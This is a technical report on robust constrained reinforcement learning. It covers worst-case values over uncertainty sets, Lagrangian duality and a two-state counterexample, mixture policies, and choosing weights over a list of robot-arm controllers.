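# Robust constrained reinforcement learning over finite and infinite sets of policies

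## The problem and the kinds of policy it can be solved over

Robust constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that seeks decision rules, or policies, that earn a high reward and respect a safety or budget limit even when the world differs from the model they were trained on. It combines the older subjects of constrained reinforcement learning, which imposes a limit but assumes the model is correct, and robust reinforcement learning, which allows for a wrong model but considers only reward. According to Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, two groups proposed heuristic methods for the combined problem in 2020. Researchers have since proved several guarantees, but these hold over very different sets of policies, from a short list of finished controllers to rules that depend on the entire history.

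A robot arm can learn in simulation to pick up a rod and push it into a hole. How firmly the gripper holds the rod depends on a friction coefficient that someone has to set in the simulator. OmniReset, an earlier training system for such tasks, set it to 100. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), a paper on training robots in up to a million parallel simulations, reports that any grasp that pressed on the object then succeeded, because the object stayed fixed in place between the pads. The team found this a significant source of the gap between simulated and real performance. They tried 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 instead and kept 2, the only one of the four at which training from scratch was stable. They chose this value to make training stable, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the friction of the real pads.

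The task may also have a safety constraint, such as that the arm must not press hard enough to crack the part. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether policies trained in simulation still meet such constraints on a real remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. The baseline was domain randomisation, the usual remedy for an inaccurate simulator. It trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters. The baseline policies met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines. The trials were few, five on the car and ten on the quadruped, but there is a reason to expect this failure. Domain randomisation constrains the average over simulators, which can be within the limit even when some of the simulators, or the real machine, are outside it. The robust approach replaces that average with a minimum.

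### Values and worst cases

Reduce the arm to ten situations (the rod on the table, in the grip, touching the rim of the hole and so on) and four commands: squeeze, ease off, push, withdraw. These are the states and actions of a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under chance. It also needs transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step; a distribution over starting states; and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later steps count for less. A policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. Its value under the model $P$ is the expected discounted total

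$$V_r^{\pi,P}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A constraint adds a second quantity at each step, the utility $c(s,a)$, which might be 1 while the contact force stays below the cracking level and 0 otherwise. Its value $V_c^{\pi,P}$ has the same form as the reward's value and must reach a threshold $b$. Many papers use an equivalent formulation with the signs flipped, minimising one cost while keeping another below a limit.

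Friction enters through $P$. The robust approach replaces the single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of models, usually a ball around a nominal model, which here is the simulator at hand. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, build it pair by pair: for every state and action, they admit all next-state distributions within a chosen distance of the nominal one. If the distance is total variation and the radius 0.1, a push that seats the rod with probability 0.7 in the simulator may seat it with probability 0.6 in the worst case. The robust value of a policy is its value in the worst model of the set,

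$$V_r(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}V_r^{\pi,P},$$

and robust policy evaluation is the job of computing that number for one fixed policy. The number is a promise about the real arm only if the real arm lies in the set. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, puts this as a probability: if a set built from data contains the true model with probability 95%, the optimal robust policy earns at least its worst-case return with at least that probability.

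The ball above is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for each state and action is a separate choice. (Grand-Clément also treats a looser version that requires independence between states only.) For a policy that looks only at the current state, robust evaluation then needs just a small change to the ordinary recursion:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big).$$

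Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor $\gamma$, so repeated sweeps converge. A sweep for the ten-state arm solves forty small minimisations. There is no such recursion for general uncertainty sets. Grand-Clément presents a proof that evaluating even one deterministic policy can be NP-hard, because an exact answer could be used to determine whether a directed graph has a cycle through every node. An efficient method for all cases is therefore unlikely to exist.

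Uncertainty about friction does not form a rectangular set, because one coefficient governs all ten states, whereas a rectangular set allows pads that are slippery during the lift and sticky during the push. An engineer can evaluate the policy at a handful of friction values, which takes little computation when only one number is uncertain. Alternatively, the engineer can enclose the friction family in a larger rectangular set. The minimum over a larger set is never higher, so a constraint that holds there also holds for the original family, but the policy must then also satisfy the constraint for combinations that cannot occur.

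### One policy, two worst models

The robust constrained MDP is the problem

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;V_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_i}(\pi)\ge b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m,$$

where $\Pi$ is the policy class, the set of policies among which the method searches and against which its result is compared. Each robust value contains its own minimum over $\mathcal{P}$, and nothing makes these minima fall on the same model. With slippery pads the rod drops out of the grip and the arm completes fewer insertions. With sticky pads a misaligned rod cannot give way, so the force on the part climbs. Here are invented values for one policy, with a utility threshold of 6:

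| | Slippery pads | Sticky pads | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward value | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Utility value | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Reward plus utility | 14 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The policy passes on average, with 6.5 against a threshold of 6, but fails with sticky pads. The bottom row matters for algorithms because it shows the error from adding reward and utility into one signal and running an ordinary robust method on it. That method would compute a worst case of 12, while the two robust values add up to 9. Its errors are always overestimates, because a single model has to lower both reward and utility at once. The worst model for the objective can differ from the worst model for the constraint even when the uncertainty set contains just two models, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) show in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes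 via Epigraph Form*.

### The Lagrangian, and why ordinary constrained problems are well behaved

The classical way to handle a constraint is to price it. The Lagrangian adds to the reward a multiplier $\lambda_i\ge 0$ times the margin by which the policy meets each constraint:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r(\pi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(V_{c_i}(\pi)-b_i\big).$$

If the multipliers are chosen after the policy to minimise $L$, any constraint violation drives $L$ to minus infinity, so $\max_\pi\min_\lambda L$ is equivalent to the original problem. Reversing the order gives the dual problem, $\min_\lambda\max_\pi L$. Its value is never below that of the original, and strong duality means that the two are equal. The dual is useful because, with one known model and fixed multipliers, $L$ is the value of a single weighted reward (up to a constant), so any standard reinforcement learning method can maximise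 it.

Whether strong duality holds depends on the policy class. Suppose there is one model and the policy class contains only two policies, a forceful one with reward value 10 and utility value 2, and a careful one with reward value 4 and utility value 8. If the utility threshold is 5, only the careful policy meets it, so the best achievable reward value is 4. In the dual problem, the forceful policy is optimal for multipliers below 1 and the careful policy for multipliers above 1. At exactly 1, both have a Lagrangian value of 7, which is the dual value, so the duality gap is 3. On a plot of reward against utility, the line through the two policies has reward 7 at the threshold, but the class contains no policy at that point.

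In an ordinary constrained MDP the class of all randomised policies, which draw a fresh action at random in each state, does have one. The proof runs through the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

A policy's value is a weighted sum of these shares, $V_r=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so it is linear in them. The shares satisfy one linear equation per state: the time spent in the state equals the time that flows into it, from the start or from other states. Conversely, as Grand-Clément shows for finite states and actions, any non-negative table of numbers that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, given by $\pi(a|s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$. Because the equations are linear, the average of two solutions is also a solution.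 Averaging the occupancy measures of the forceful and the careful policy yields a randomised policy with utility 5 and reward 7, which lies on the line. If no other policy lies above the line, this closes the gap.

Averaging occupancy measures differs from averaging action probabilities. Suppose the first policy spends 30% of its discounted time at the rim of the hole and always eases off there, while the second spends 10% of its time there and always pushes. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that eases off at the rim with probability 0.15/0.20, or 75%, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives 50%.

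This convexity argument goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) applies it to continuous, bounded sets of states and actions. The paper treats the best achievable reward as a function of the thresholds and shows, by averaging occupancy measures, that this function is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. A standard theorem of convex analysis then gives strong duality if Slater's condition holds, which requires some policy in the class to satisfy every constraint by a margin, $V_{c_i}(\pi)\ge b_i+\zeta$ with $\zeta>0$. Without such a policy, the only line that touches the graph at the threshold may be vertical, which no finite multiplier can represent.

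Slater's condition also bounds the best multiplier, and this use of it does carry over to the robust problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best Lagrangian value at $\lambda=0$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. At any other $\lambda$ it is at least $\lambda\zeta$, since the policy that satisfies the constraint with margin $\zeta$ achieves that much. With a single constraint, the best multiplier therefore cannot exceed $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ (Wang and colleagues state the bound with an extra factor of 2). An algorithm can then limit its search to an interval, though the interval is long when $\zeta$ is small. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\zeta=0.1$, it runs from 0 to 1,000.

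Strong duality means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers may still violate the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a central state and two outposts. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and otherwise as much as possible at the centre. Flipping a fair coin at every decision solves the problem. But when both multipliers have their optimal value of 1, a step in any of the three states adds the same amount to the Lagrangian, so every policy maximises it, including one that never visits the second outpost.

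In the robust problem, occupancy measures depend on the transition model, and each policy has its own worst-case model. The averaging step can therefore fail, and strong duality can fail with it.

### Policy classes in order of size

For an ordinary MDP without constraints, the choice of policy class hardly matters, because some deterministic stationary policy is as good as any other policy. "Stationary" means that the choice of action depends only on the current state. Grand-Clément calls the result that includes this the fundamental theorem of MDPs. With constraints, the choice of class can matter. In the example with the two outposts, a deterministic stationary policy always goes from the centre to the same outpost, so no such policy satisfies both requirements. The table gives the usual classes and their sizes for ten states and four actions.

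| Policy class | What a member is | Size for the ten-state arm |
|---|---|---|
| Listed set | One of some finished controllers | As many as the list holds, say 20 |
| All deterministic stationary policies | One fixed action per state | $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ |
| All randomised stationary policies | Action probabilities for each state | A continuum of $10\times 3=30$ dimensions |
| Parametric policies | The setting of a formula or neural network with $d$ adjustable numbers | A continuum of at most $d$ dimensions |
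| History-dependent policies | Action probabilities for each possible past | Infinitely many dimensions |

The set of deterministic policies is finite, and a computer could evaluate all of them if there were a million. But their number grows exponentially with the number of states, and at 100 states it has 61 digits. Randomised policies add three free probabilities per state, since the fourth follows from the other three.

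The place of parametric policies in this order depends on the parametrisation. For the ten-state arm, a formula with five adjustable numbers covers a surface of at most five dimensions inside the 30-dimensional continuum, and the best policy may not lie on it. A table with a separate adjustable score for every state and action comes arbitrarily close to every randomised stationary policy. For the ordinary problem, Paternain and colleagues show that if every policy can be matched by some parameter setting with a total difference in action probabilities below $\epsilon$ in each state, the occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The effect of small errors therefore stays bounded over a long run.

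History-dependent policies far outnumber the other kinds. Over the first three decisions alone, the arm can face 10 + 400 + 16,000 = 16,410 different histories, which gives $4^{16410}$ deterministic rules, a number with nearly ten thousand digits. Memory can still be well worth this added complexity when the model is uncertain. In an example from Grand-Clément, a decision-maker repeatedly returns to a junction where one action leads to a state with a reward and the other to a state without one, and the uncertainty set contains two models that differ in which action leads where. The best stationary policy chooses between the actions with equal probability at every visit. A policy with memory does this only once, sees which state it reaches, and chooses correctly from then on. At $\gamma=0.9$, the worst-case value is 2.37 for the stationary policy and 4.29 for the policy with memory, compared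 with 4.74 for a decision-maker who knows the model from the start. The arm could learn about its pads in the same way from the first grasp, as long as the friction stays constant for the rest of the episode. In a footnote, As and colleagues acknowledge that only history-dependent policies form a complete class under domain randomisation, but they use stationary ones for simplicity.

The size of the policy class is separate from the size of the state space. The ten-state arm has a finite state space but infinitely many randomised policies. Twenty frozen neural networks that take joint angles and camera images as input form a finite class over an infinite state space. A result for "tabular" problems, which have finitely many states and actions, may therefore cover an infinite policy class, as the one by Kitamura and colleagues does. A result for a finite policy class may apply to a real robot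 with continuous joint angles, if someone can evaluate each policy. The uncertainty set can also be finite or infinite, independently of both.

### What to ask of a guarantee

A guarantee for this problem has to specify the class of policies it is measured against, because the same $\epsilon$ can mean quite different things for different classes. A policy within $\epsilon$ of the best of twenty fixed controllers may still be far worse than a controller outside that set. Kitamura and colleagues compare against all randomised stationary policies and acknowledge that policies with memory can do better in general robust problems. Ganguly and colleagues compare against any Markovian policy, meaning one that depends on the past only through the current state. They contrast this with an earlier method whose class is an ensemble of all the policies learned so far and therefore grows with every round.

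Slater's condition is mild and usually easy to defend, but Ganguly and colleagues need a stronger assumption for their zero-violation result. The optimal policy itself must satisfy every constraint with a known margin. In the special case of a single model, this is a severe restriction, because it holds only when the constraints don't lower the best achievable reward. If the optimal policy had a margin and some infeasible policy had a higher reward, mixing in a little of the infeasible policy's occupancy measure would raise the reward and still satisfy the constraints, which contradicts optimality. Their second result doesn't require knowing the margin but allows a violation of up to $\epsilon$.

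Both groups also assume an oracle, a subroutine that returns the robust value of any policy the algorithm gives it. Kitamura and colleagues measure the complexity of their method by the number of oracle calls. For a small rectangular problem, the recursion above can compute the robust value. For a robot that sees through cameras, each call returns a statistical estimate that requires simulated experience. Ganguly and colleagues argue that the bisection search in Kitamura and colleagues' method can fail when these estimates are noisy.

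## Deciding what to randomise: actions or whole policies

The proof of strong duality for an ordinary constrained problem averages the occupancy measures of two policies. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives an equivalent argument that the occupancy measures form a polytope (a convex body with flat sides), so the constrained problem is a linear program and the standard duality theorem applies. Both arguments rely on a single transition model, which supplies the coefficients of the linear equations that every occupancy measure satisfies.

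With an uncertainty set, a policy has one occupancy measure for each model, and its robust value uses whichever of them is worst:

$$V_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi,P}(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

For a given model $P$, the policy whose occupancy measure is the average of those of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ is

$$\pi'_P(a|s)=\frac{d^{\pi_1,P}(s,a)+d^{\pi_2,P}(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\big(d^{\pi_1,P}(s,a')+d^{\pi_2,P}(s,a')\big)}.$$

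But this formula contains $P$. The proof would need one policy that reproduces the average both in the worst model for the reward and in the worst model for the utility, and the formula generally gives a different policy for each. Arnob Ghosh pointed out in 2024 that the standard proof fails here, which left open whether duality itself fails.

### A counterexample with two states

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) settled the question in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* with an example that has only two states and two actions. I will call the states home and away in place of the paper's symbols.

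At home the agent can stay, which always works, or try to leave, which succeeds with an uncertain probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75. When away, it always returns home on the next step. Each step at home earns a reward of 1, and each step away earns a utility of 1. The episode starts at home, and $\gamma=0.5$. The uncertainty set is rectangular and the policy class contains every randomised stationary policy, so the example does not depend on a non-rectangular set or a restricted policy class.

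Only one choice matters: the probability $x$ of trying to leave when at home. The reward is lowest when attempts succeed often ($q=0.75$), and the utility is lowest when they seldom succeed ($q=0.25$). The robust values are

$$V_r(x)=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad V_c(x)=\frac{2x}{8+x},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad V_r=\frac{2-V_c}{1+V_c}.$$

If $q$ were known, the discounted time at home and away would add up to 2, and the trade-off would be the straight line $V_r=2-V_c$. Uncertainty makes the curve sag below the straight line between its endpoints:

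| Probability of trying to leave | Robust utility | Robust reward | Reward on the line between the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8/17 | 1/9 | 1.700 | 1.727 |
| 1 | 2/9 | 1.455 | 1.455 |

For a utility threshold of 1/9, the best randomised policy earns 1.7. The dual value is 19/11, or about 1.727, at a multiplier of 27/11. The duality gap is therefore 3/110, about 0.027.

These figures are a recalculation, because the numbers printed in the paper are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but no policy can meet that threshold, because the utility would reach only 2/3 even if every attempt to leave succeeded. Their formula for the best policy then gives an action probability of 8 and an "optimal" value above the dual value, both impossible. The theorem still holds, as the threshold of 1/9 shows. The gap can also be larger. With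 $\gamma=0.99$, a success probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a threshold at half the highest achievable robust utility, the best randomised policy earns 70.2 and the dual value is 76.4.

The example also shows that averaging occupancy measures can fail because the average corresponds to different policies in different models. This happens when the policy that always stays and the policy that always tries to leave are given equal weight. In the worst model for the reward, their average is the occupancy measure of the policy with $x=8/19$, which earns 19/11 but has a robust utility of only 1/10, below the threshold. In the worst model for the utility, the average is the occupancy measure of the policy with $x=8/17$, which meets the threshold but earns only 1.7.

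For an algorithm, the trouble is that no multiplier leads to the right policy. At 27/11, only the two extreme policies maximise the Lagrangian. One has no utility at all, and the other gives up more reward than the constraint requires. The best feasible policy has a lower Lagrangian value than either. Ma and colleagues caution that a gap does not rule out global convergence for methods that update policy and multipliers together, but they avoid multipliers in their own algorithm. (The term "strong duality" has a second meaning in this literature. Grand-Clément uses it for exchanging the order of policy and worst model in a robust problem without constraints. The counterexample does not affect that result.)

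### Drawing a whole policy

We can reach the missing point on the line by tossing a fair coin before each episode to choose between always staying and always trying to leave, then following the chosen policy to the end. The two policies' robust rewards average 19/11, and their robust utilities average 1/9.

This is a mixture policy. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, define one by a finite list of deterministic policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ and weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T$ that add up to 1. At the start of an episode the agent draws $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and uses it throughout. The definition of its robust value is

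$$V(\mu)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i\,V(\pi_i),$$

for the reward and for every utility alike. Their Proposition 3.1 states that if the policy class consists of all such mixtures, strong duality holds whenever Slater's condition does.

The proof in the paper observes that the values are linear in the weights, so the problem is convex, and then cites the standard theorem. It is worth following that theorem through, because the details show what it needs. Let $v$ be the highest reward value that feasible mixtures can reach or approach. Let $A$ be the set of all $(z,t)$, with $z$ a list of $m$ margins and $t$ a reward level, for which some mixture satisfies

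$$V_{c_i}(\mu)-b_i\ge z_i\ \text{ for all } i,\qquad V_r(\mu)\ge t.$$

1. The set $A$ is convex. Given two of its points, draw between the two corresponding mixtures with the desired weights. The result is again a mixture, and by linearity its values are the weighted averages.
2. No point of $A$ has all margins equal to zero and a reward level above $v$. The point $(0,v)$ is therefore not in the interior of $A$, and a hyperplane through it has all of $A$ on one side. In other words, there are numbers $\kappa,\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, not all zero, with $\kappa t+\sum_i\lambda_i z_i\le\kappa v$ throughout $A$. None of them is negative, because $A$ extends without limit towards lower margins and lower rewards.
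3. Slater's condition rules out $\kappa=0$. Otherwise $\sum_i\lambda_i z_i\le 0$ would hold throughout $A$, but the policy with room to spare supplies a point where every $z_i$ is positive.
4. Dividing by $\kappa$ and renaming the multipliers gives $V_r(\mu)+\sum_i\lambda_i(V_{c_i}(\mu)-b_i)\le v$ for every mixture. The dual value is thus at most $v$. Since it is never below $v$ either, the two are equal.

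The paper's Lagrangian has a minus sign in front of the constraint margin, but the sign has to be plus when utilities must stay above a threshold.

### Is it still the same problem?

Ma and colleagues object that the proposition obtains duality by changing the policy space. The classical problem is to find a policy that randomises its actions, whereas Zhang and colleagues consider only distributions over deterministic policies, with one policy drawn at the start. Ma and colleagues argue that this redefines the problem and leaves the original unsolved.

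This description is correct. The best mixture in the two-state example earns more than any randomised stationary policy, so it can't solve the problem over stationary policies. But the classical definition doesn't determine which class is natural once the model is uncertain. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, so drawing whole policies adds nothing, and the choice between the two classes matters only in the robust problem.

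A mixture is also less exotic than the objection suggests. An agent that remembers its own actions can imitate one without an initial draw. After a history $h$ that ends in state $s_t$, it chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a|h)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a|s_t),\qquad w_i(h)\propto\alpha_i\prod_{k<t}\pi_i(a_k|s_k).$$

The weight $w_i(h)$ is the probability that the mixture drew $\pi_i$, given the history $h$. The transition probabilities cancel out of it, so the same rule reproduces the mixture in every model. Game theorists call this equivalence Kuhn's theorem. In the two-state example, the rule is to toss a coin at the first step and repeat the first action from then on. The gap that Ma and colleagues found therefore applies only to policies without memory.

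The objection is stronger for deployment. Under the even mixture, half of all episodes run a policy that never tries to leave and has a utility of 0. The constraint holds for the average over draws. If a manufacturer draws once for each machine and keeps that controller, about half the machines will earn no utility, whereas the randomised policy with $x=8/17$ gives every machine an expected utility of at least 1/9. Someone who has to certify a single fixed controller can't use a guarantee for a mixture.

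Another weakness of the definition is that it mixes only deterministic policies, which can lower the reward as well as raise it. It lowers the reward if the two-state example keeps its transitions but every attempt to leave earns a utility of 1 and every other step earns a reward of 1. The worst-case models for utility and reward are then swapped. The utility is lowest when the agent leaves often, because it has fewer chances to try, and the reward is lowest when it leaves rarely. A policy that tries to leave with probability one half has a robust utility of 0.84 and a robust reward of 1.06. A mixture of the two deterministic policies with the same robust utility has a robust reward of only 0.97. Strong duality holds for these mixtures by Proposition 3.1, but their best value is below that of an ordinary randomised policy. Mixing randomised policies avoids this loss, because that class contains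 both the randomised policies themselves and all mixtures of deterministic ones. The proof above applies to it without change.

### Does the worst case depend on the draw?

Zhang and colleagues take the worst case separately for each policy and then average. It is as if an adversary saw which policy the agent had drawn and chose the model to suit. If the adversary has to choose before the draw, or can't see its result, the robust value is instead

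$$V^{\text{hidden}}(\mu)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_i\alpha_i\,V^{\pi_i,P}.$$

The two definitions can differ a great deal. Suppose the uncertainty set contains two models, and policies A and B have these utilities:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Even mixture, draw hidden | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Even mixture, draw revealed | – | – | 0 |

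With a utility threshold of 1, the mixture is feasible if the draw is hidden and infeasible if it is revealed. The value with a hidden draw is never lower than with a revealed one, because the same model must be used against every policy when the draw is hidden. A constraint that holds with a revealed draw therefore also holds with a hidden one, but the converse can fail.

The proof of strong duality works under either definition, because Step 1 requires only that drawing between two mixtures yields at least the weighted average of their values. This holds when the draw is revealed, since the values are then linear in the weights. It also holds when the draw is hidden, since the values are then a minimum of linear functions, which is concave.

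For a fixed physical quantity, such as the friction of a robot's gripper pads, the hidden draw is the natural choice, because the friction is already set when the policy is drawn. Work on one-off decisions supports taking this case seriously. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) study random draws that are independent of all the uncertain factors. They show that when the probability distribution is itself uncertain, for a broad family of cautious criteria there are problems in which a random decision strictly beats every deterministic one. That advantage depends on the draw being independent. If a forceful policy wears down the pads, the draw affects the friction, and the average of the separate worst cases is the safer number.

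Independence can also fail during an episode. In *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024), nature and the controller choose at the same time at every stage, and nature's choice can depend on the history. Such a dynamic adversary doesn't see the current action, but past actions may reveal which policy the agent drew. In Grand-Clément's junction, one of two actions leads to a reward, and the two models differ in which one. If the model stays fixed, an even draw between "always the first action" and "always the second" has a worst-case value of 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$, the same as tossing a fresh coin at every visit. If the adversary can choose the model anew at each step, it knows after the first visit which action the agent will take for the rest of the episode, and the value of the mixture falls to 0.45. Randomising actions is better than randomising whole policies against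 this adversary, because the history doesn't help to predict a fresh coin toss and the value stays at 2.37.

In some problems, hiding the drawn policy from the adversary makes no difference. If the uncertainty set is rectangular and no two policies in the mixture share an uncertain state-action pair, the adversary can choose one model that is worst for every policy. This holds in the two-state counterexample, where only one of the two policies ever tries to leave, so the even mixture closes the duality gap under both definitions.

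### Infinite classes and short mixtures

The derivations below are original to this report but use only standard convex analysis. Except where the text mentions a hidden draw, they concern mixtures whose robust value is the average of their policies' separate worst cases.

Strong duality for mixtures does not require a finite class of policies. The proof needs values to be bounded, which discounting guarantees for bounded rewards, and it needs randomising between two mixtures to give another mixture. It does not need an optimal mixture to exist, since $v$ may be a level that mixtures approach without reaching. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses a similar argument for a problem without an uncertainty set. It mixes sequences of successively better policies to show that the optimal cost is a convex function of the constraint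 level, and notes that duality concerns optimal values, whether or not any policy attains them.

An optimal mixture also needs very few policies: at most $m+1$ for $m$ constraints. Suppose a mixture gives positive weight to more than $m+1$ policies. Look for changes $\delta_i$ to the weights that leave their sum and all $m$ utilities as they are:

$$\sum_i\delta_i=0,\qquad \sum_i\delta_i\,V_{c_j}(\pi_i)=0\quad\text{for } j=1,\dots,m.$$

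These are $m+1$ linear equations in more than $m+1$ unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution. We choose its sign so that the change does not lower the reward. Some of the $\delta_i$ are negative because they add up to zero, so we can move the weights in this direction until one weight reaches zero. The mixture then has one fewer policy, the same utilities and at least the same reward. We repeat this until at most $m+1$ policies remain.

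With one constraint, two policies are enough, as in the two-state example. In a simulated car-racing task with two constraints, Zhang and colleagues ran their algorithm for 25 rounds and weighted the resulting policies equally. Given the robust values of those policies, the procedure above would find a mixture of at most three of them that is at least as good.

A hidden draw can require more policies. Suppose there are $K$ models, $K$ policies and no constraints, and policy $k$ earns 1 in model $k$ and 0 in the others. The best mixture gives every policy the weight $1/K$, and leaving out any policy reduces the worst case to 0. In general, the same elimination argument has to preserve the values in each model separately, so it gives a bound of $K(m+1)$ policies. It gives no bound for a ball with infinitely many models.

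However, an infinite class can lack an optimal mixture. Softmax policies, a common choice for neural networks, give every action a positive probability. In the two-state example, this excludes the policy that always stays and the policy that always tries to leave. Mixtures of softmax policies can get arbitrarily close to a reward of 19/11 at the threshold of 1/9, but none reaches it. The dual value is still 19/11, so there is no duality gap.

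Compactness prevents this. A class is compact if every sequence of its policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the class. The class of all randomised stationary policies is compact when states and actions are finite. Grand-Clément shows that the robust value of a limit policy is at least the limit of the robust values of the policies converging to it. If a sequence of feasible mixtures, each with at most $m+1$ policies, has rewards that approach $v$, then some subsequence has converging policies and weights. The limit of that subsequence is a mixture that meets the constraints and earns $v$.

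An infinite class makes it difficult to find the $m+1$ policies. Once they and their robust values are known, a small linear program gives the weights. But the search has to pick them out of infinitely many policies, and each may be a poor choice on its own. In the two-state example, one violates the constraint and the other earns less than the best randomised policy.

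## Solving over a listed set of policies

The search is unnecessary when the candidate policies are already on a list. A team may have twenty trained controllers for the robot arm, left over from different training runs, and want to know which of them to run and how often. For a list of $N$ policies, solving the constrained problem takes four steps:

1. Compute the robust reward $r_i$ and the robust utility $c_i$ of every policy (with several constraints, one utility for each).
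2. Solve a linear program for the weights of the best mixture.
3. Compare the mixture's reward with the dual value, to confirm that no other weights do better.
4. At the start of each episode, draw a policy according to the weights and follow it to the end.

Nearly all the work is in the first step. The later steps use only the computed values, so the list can contain policies of any kind, including neural networks. For policies with memory, the team must decide which adversary to evaluate against. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) describes a policy with memory that exactly meets its constraint if the worst model stays fixed for the whole episode, but violates it if the adversary can change the model at every step. For policies that depend only on the current state, the two evaluations give the same value when the uncertainty set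 is rectangular.

### A worked example

Take three invented controllers for the arm and a utility threshold of 5:

| Controller | Robust reward | Robust utility | Lagrangian value at multiplier 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 7.75 |
| Steady | 7 | 6 | 7.75 |
| Gentle | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The fast controller fails the constraint. The best single choice is the steady one, which earns 7 and exceeds the threshold by 1. A mixture can trade this surplus for reward by running the fast controller now and then. The best weights solve

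$$\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_i\alpha_i r_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\alpha_i c_i\ge 5,\quad\sum_i\alpha_i=1,\quad\alpha_i\ge 0.$$

With one constraint, we can solve this graphically. If we plot each controller as a point, with utility on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis, the mixtures with the highest reward for their utility lie on the line segments from fast to steady and from steady to gentle. The threshold of 5 is three quarters of the way from the fast controller's utility of 2 to the steady controller's 6, so the best mixture puts weight 1/4 on fast and 3/4 on steady. Its utility is $\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac34\cdot 6=5$ and its reward is $\tfrac14\cdot 10+\tfrac34\cdot 7=7.75$. Mixing fast with gentle can also meet the threshold, but gives a reward of only 7.

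Ganguly and Ghosh solve a linear program of the same form inside their own algorithm, with actions in place of policies. They note that the string construction takes time of order $|A|\log|A|$ for $|A|$ actions. For a list of $N$ policies it takes time of order $N\log N$, which is negligible compared with the time for the robust evaluations. With several constraints, the linear program needs a standard solver.

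The dual value shows that no feasible mixture can earn more than 7.75. For a multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian values of the three controllers are $10-3\lambda$, $7+\lambda$ and $3+4\lambda$. A feasible mixture earns at most its own Lagrangian value, which is a weighted average of these three, so the largest of them is an upper bound on its reward. This bound is 10 at $\lambda=0$, 8 at $\lambda=1$ and 7.75 at $\lambda=0.75$. Since the mixture earns exactly 7.75, its weights and $\lambda=0.75$ are both optimal. The multiplier also gives the rate at which the best reward falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by 0.1 lowers the best reward by 0.075.

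If the team has to choose a single controller, the upper bound stays at 7.75 but the best reward is 7, so the duality gap is 0.75. The size of the gap depends on where the threshold lies relative to the policies on the list:

| Threshold | Best single controller earns | Best mixture earns | Duality gap without mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 7 | 7.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
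| 7 | 3 | 5.67 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

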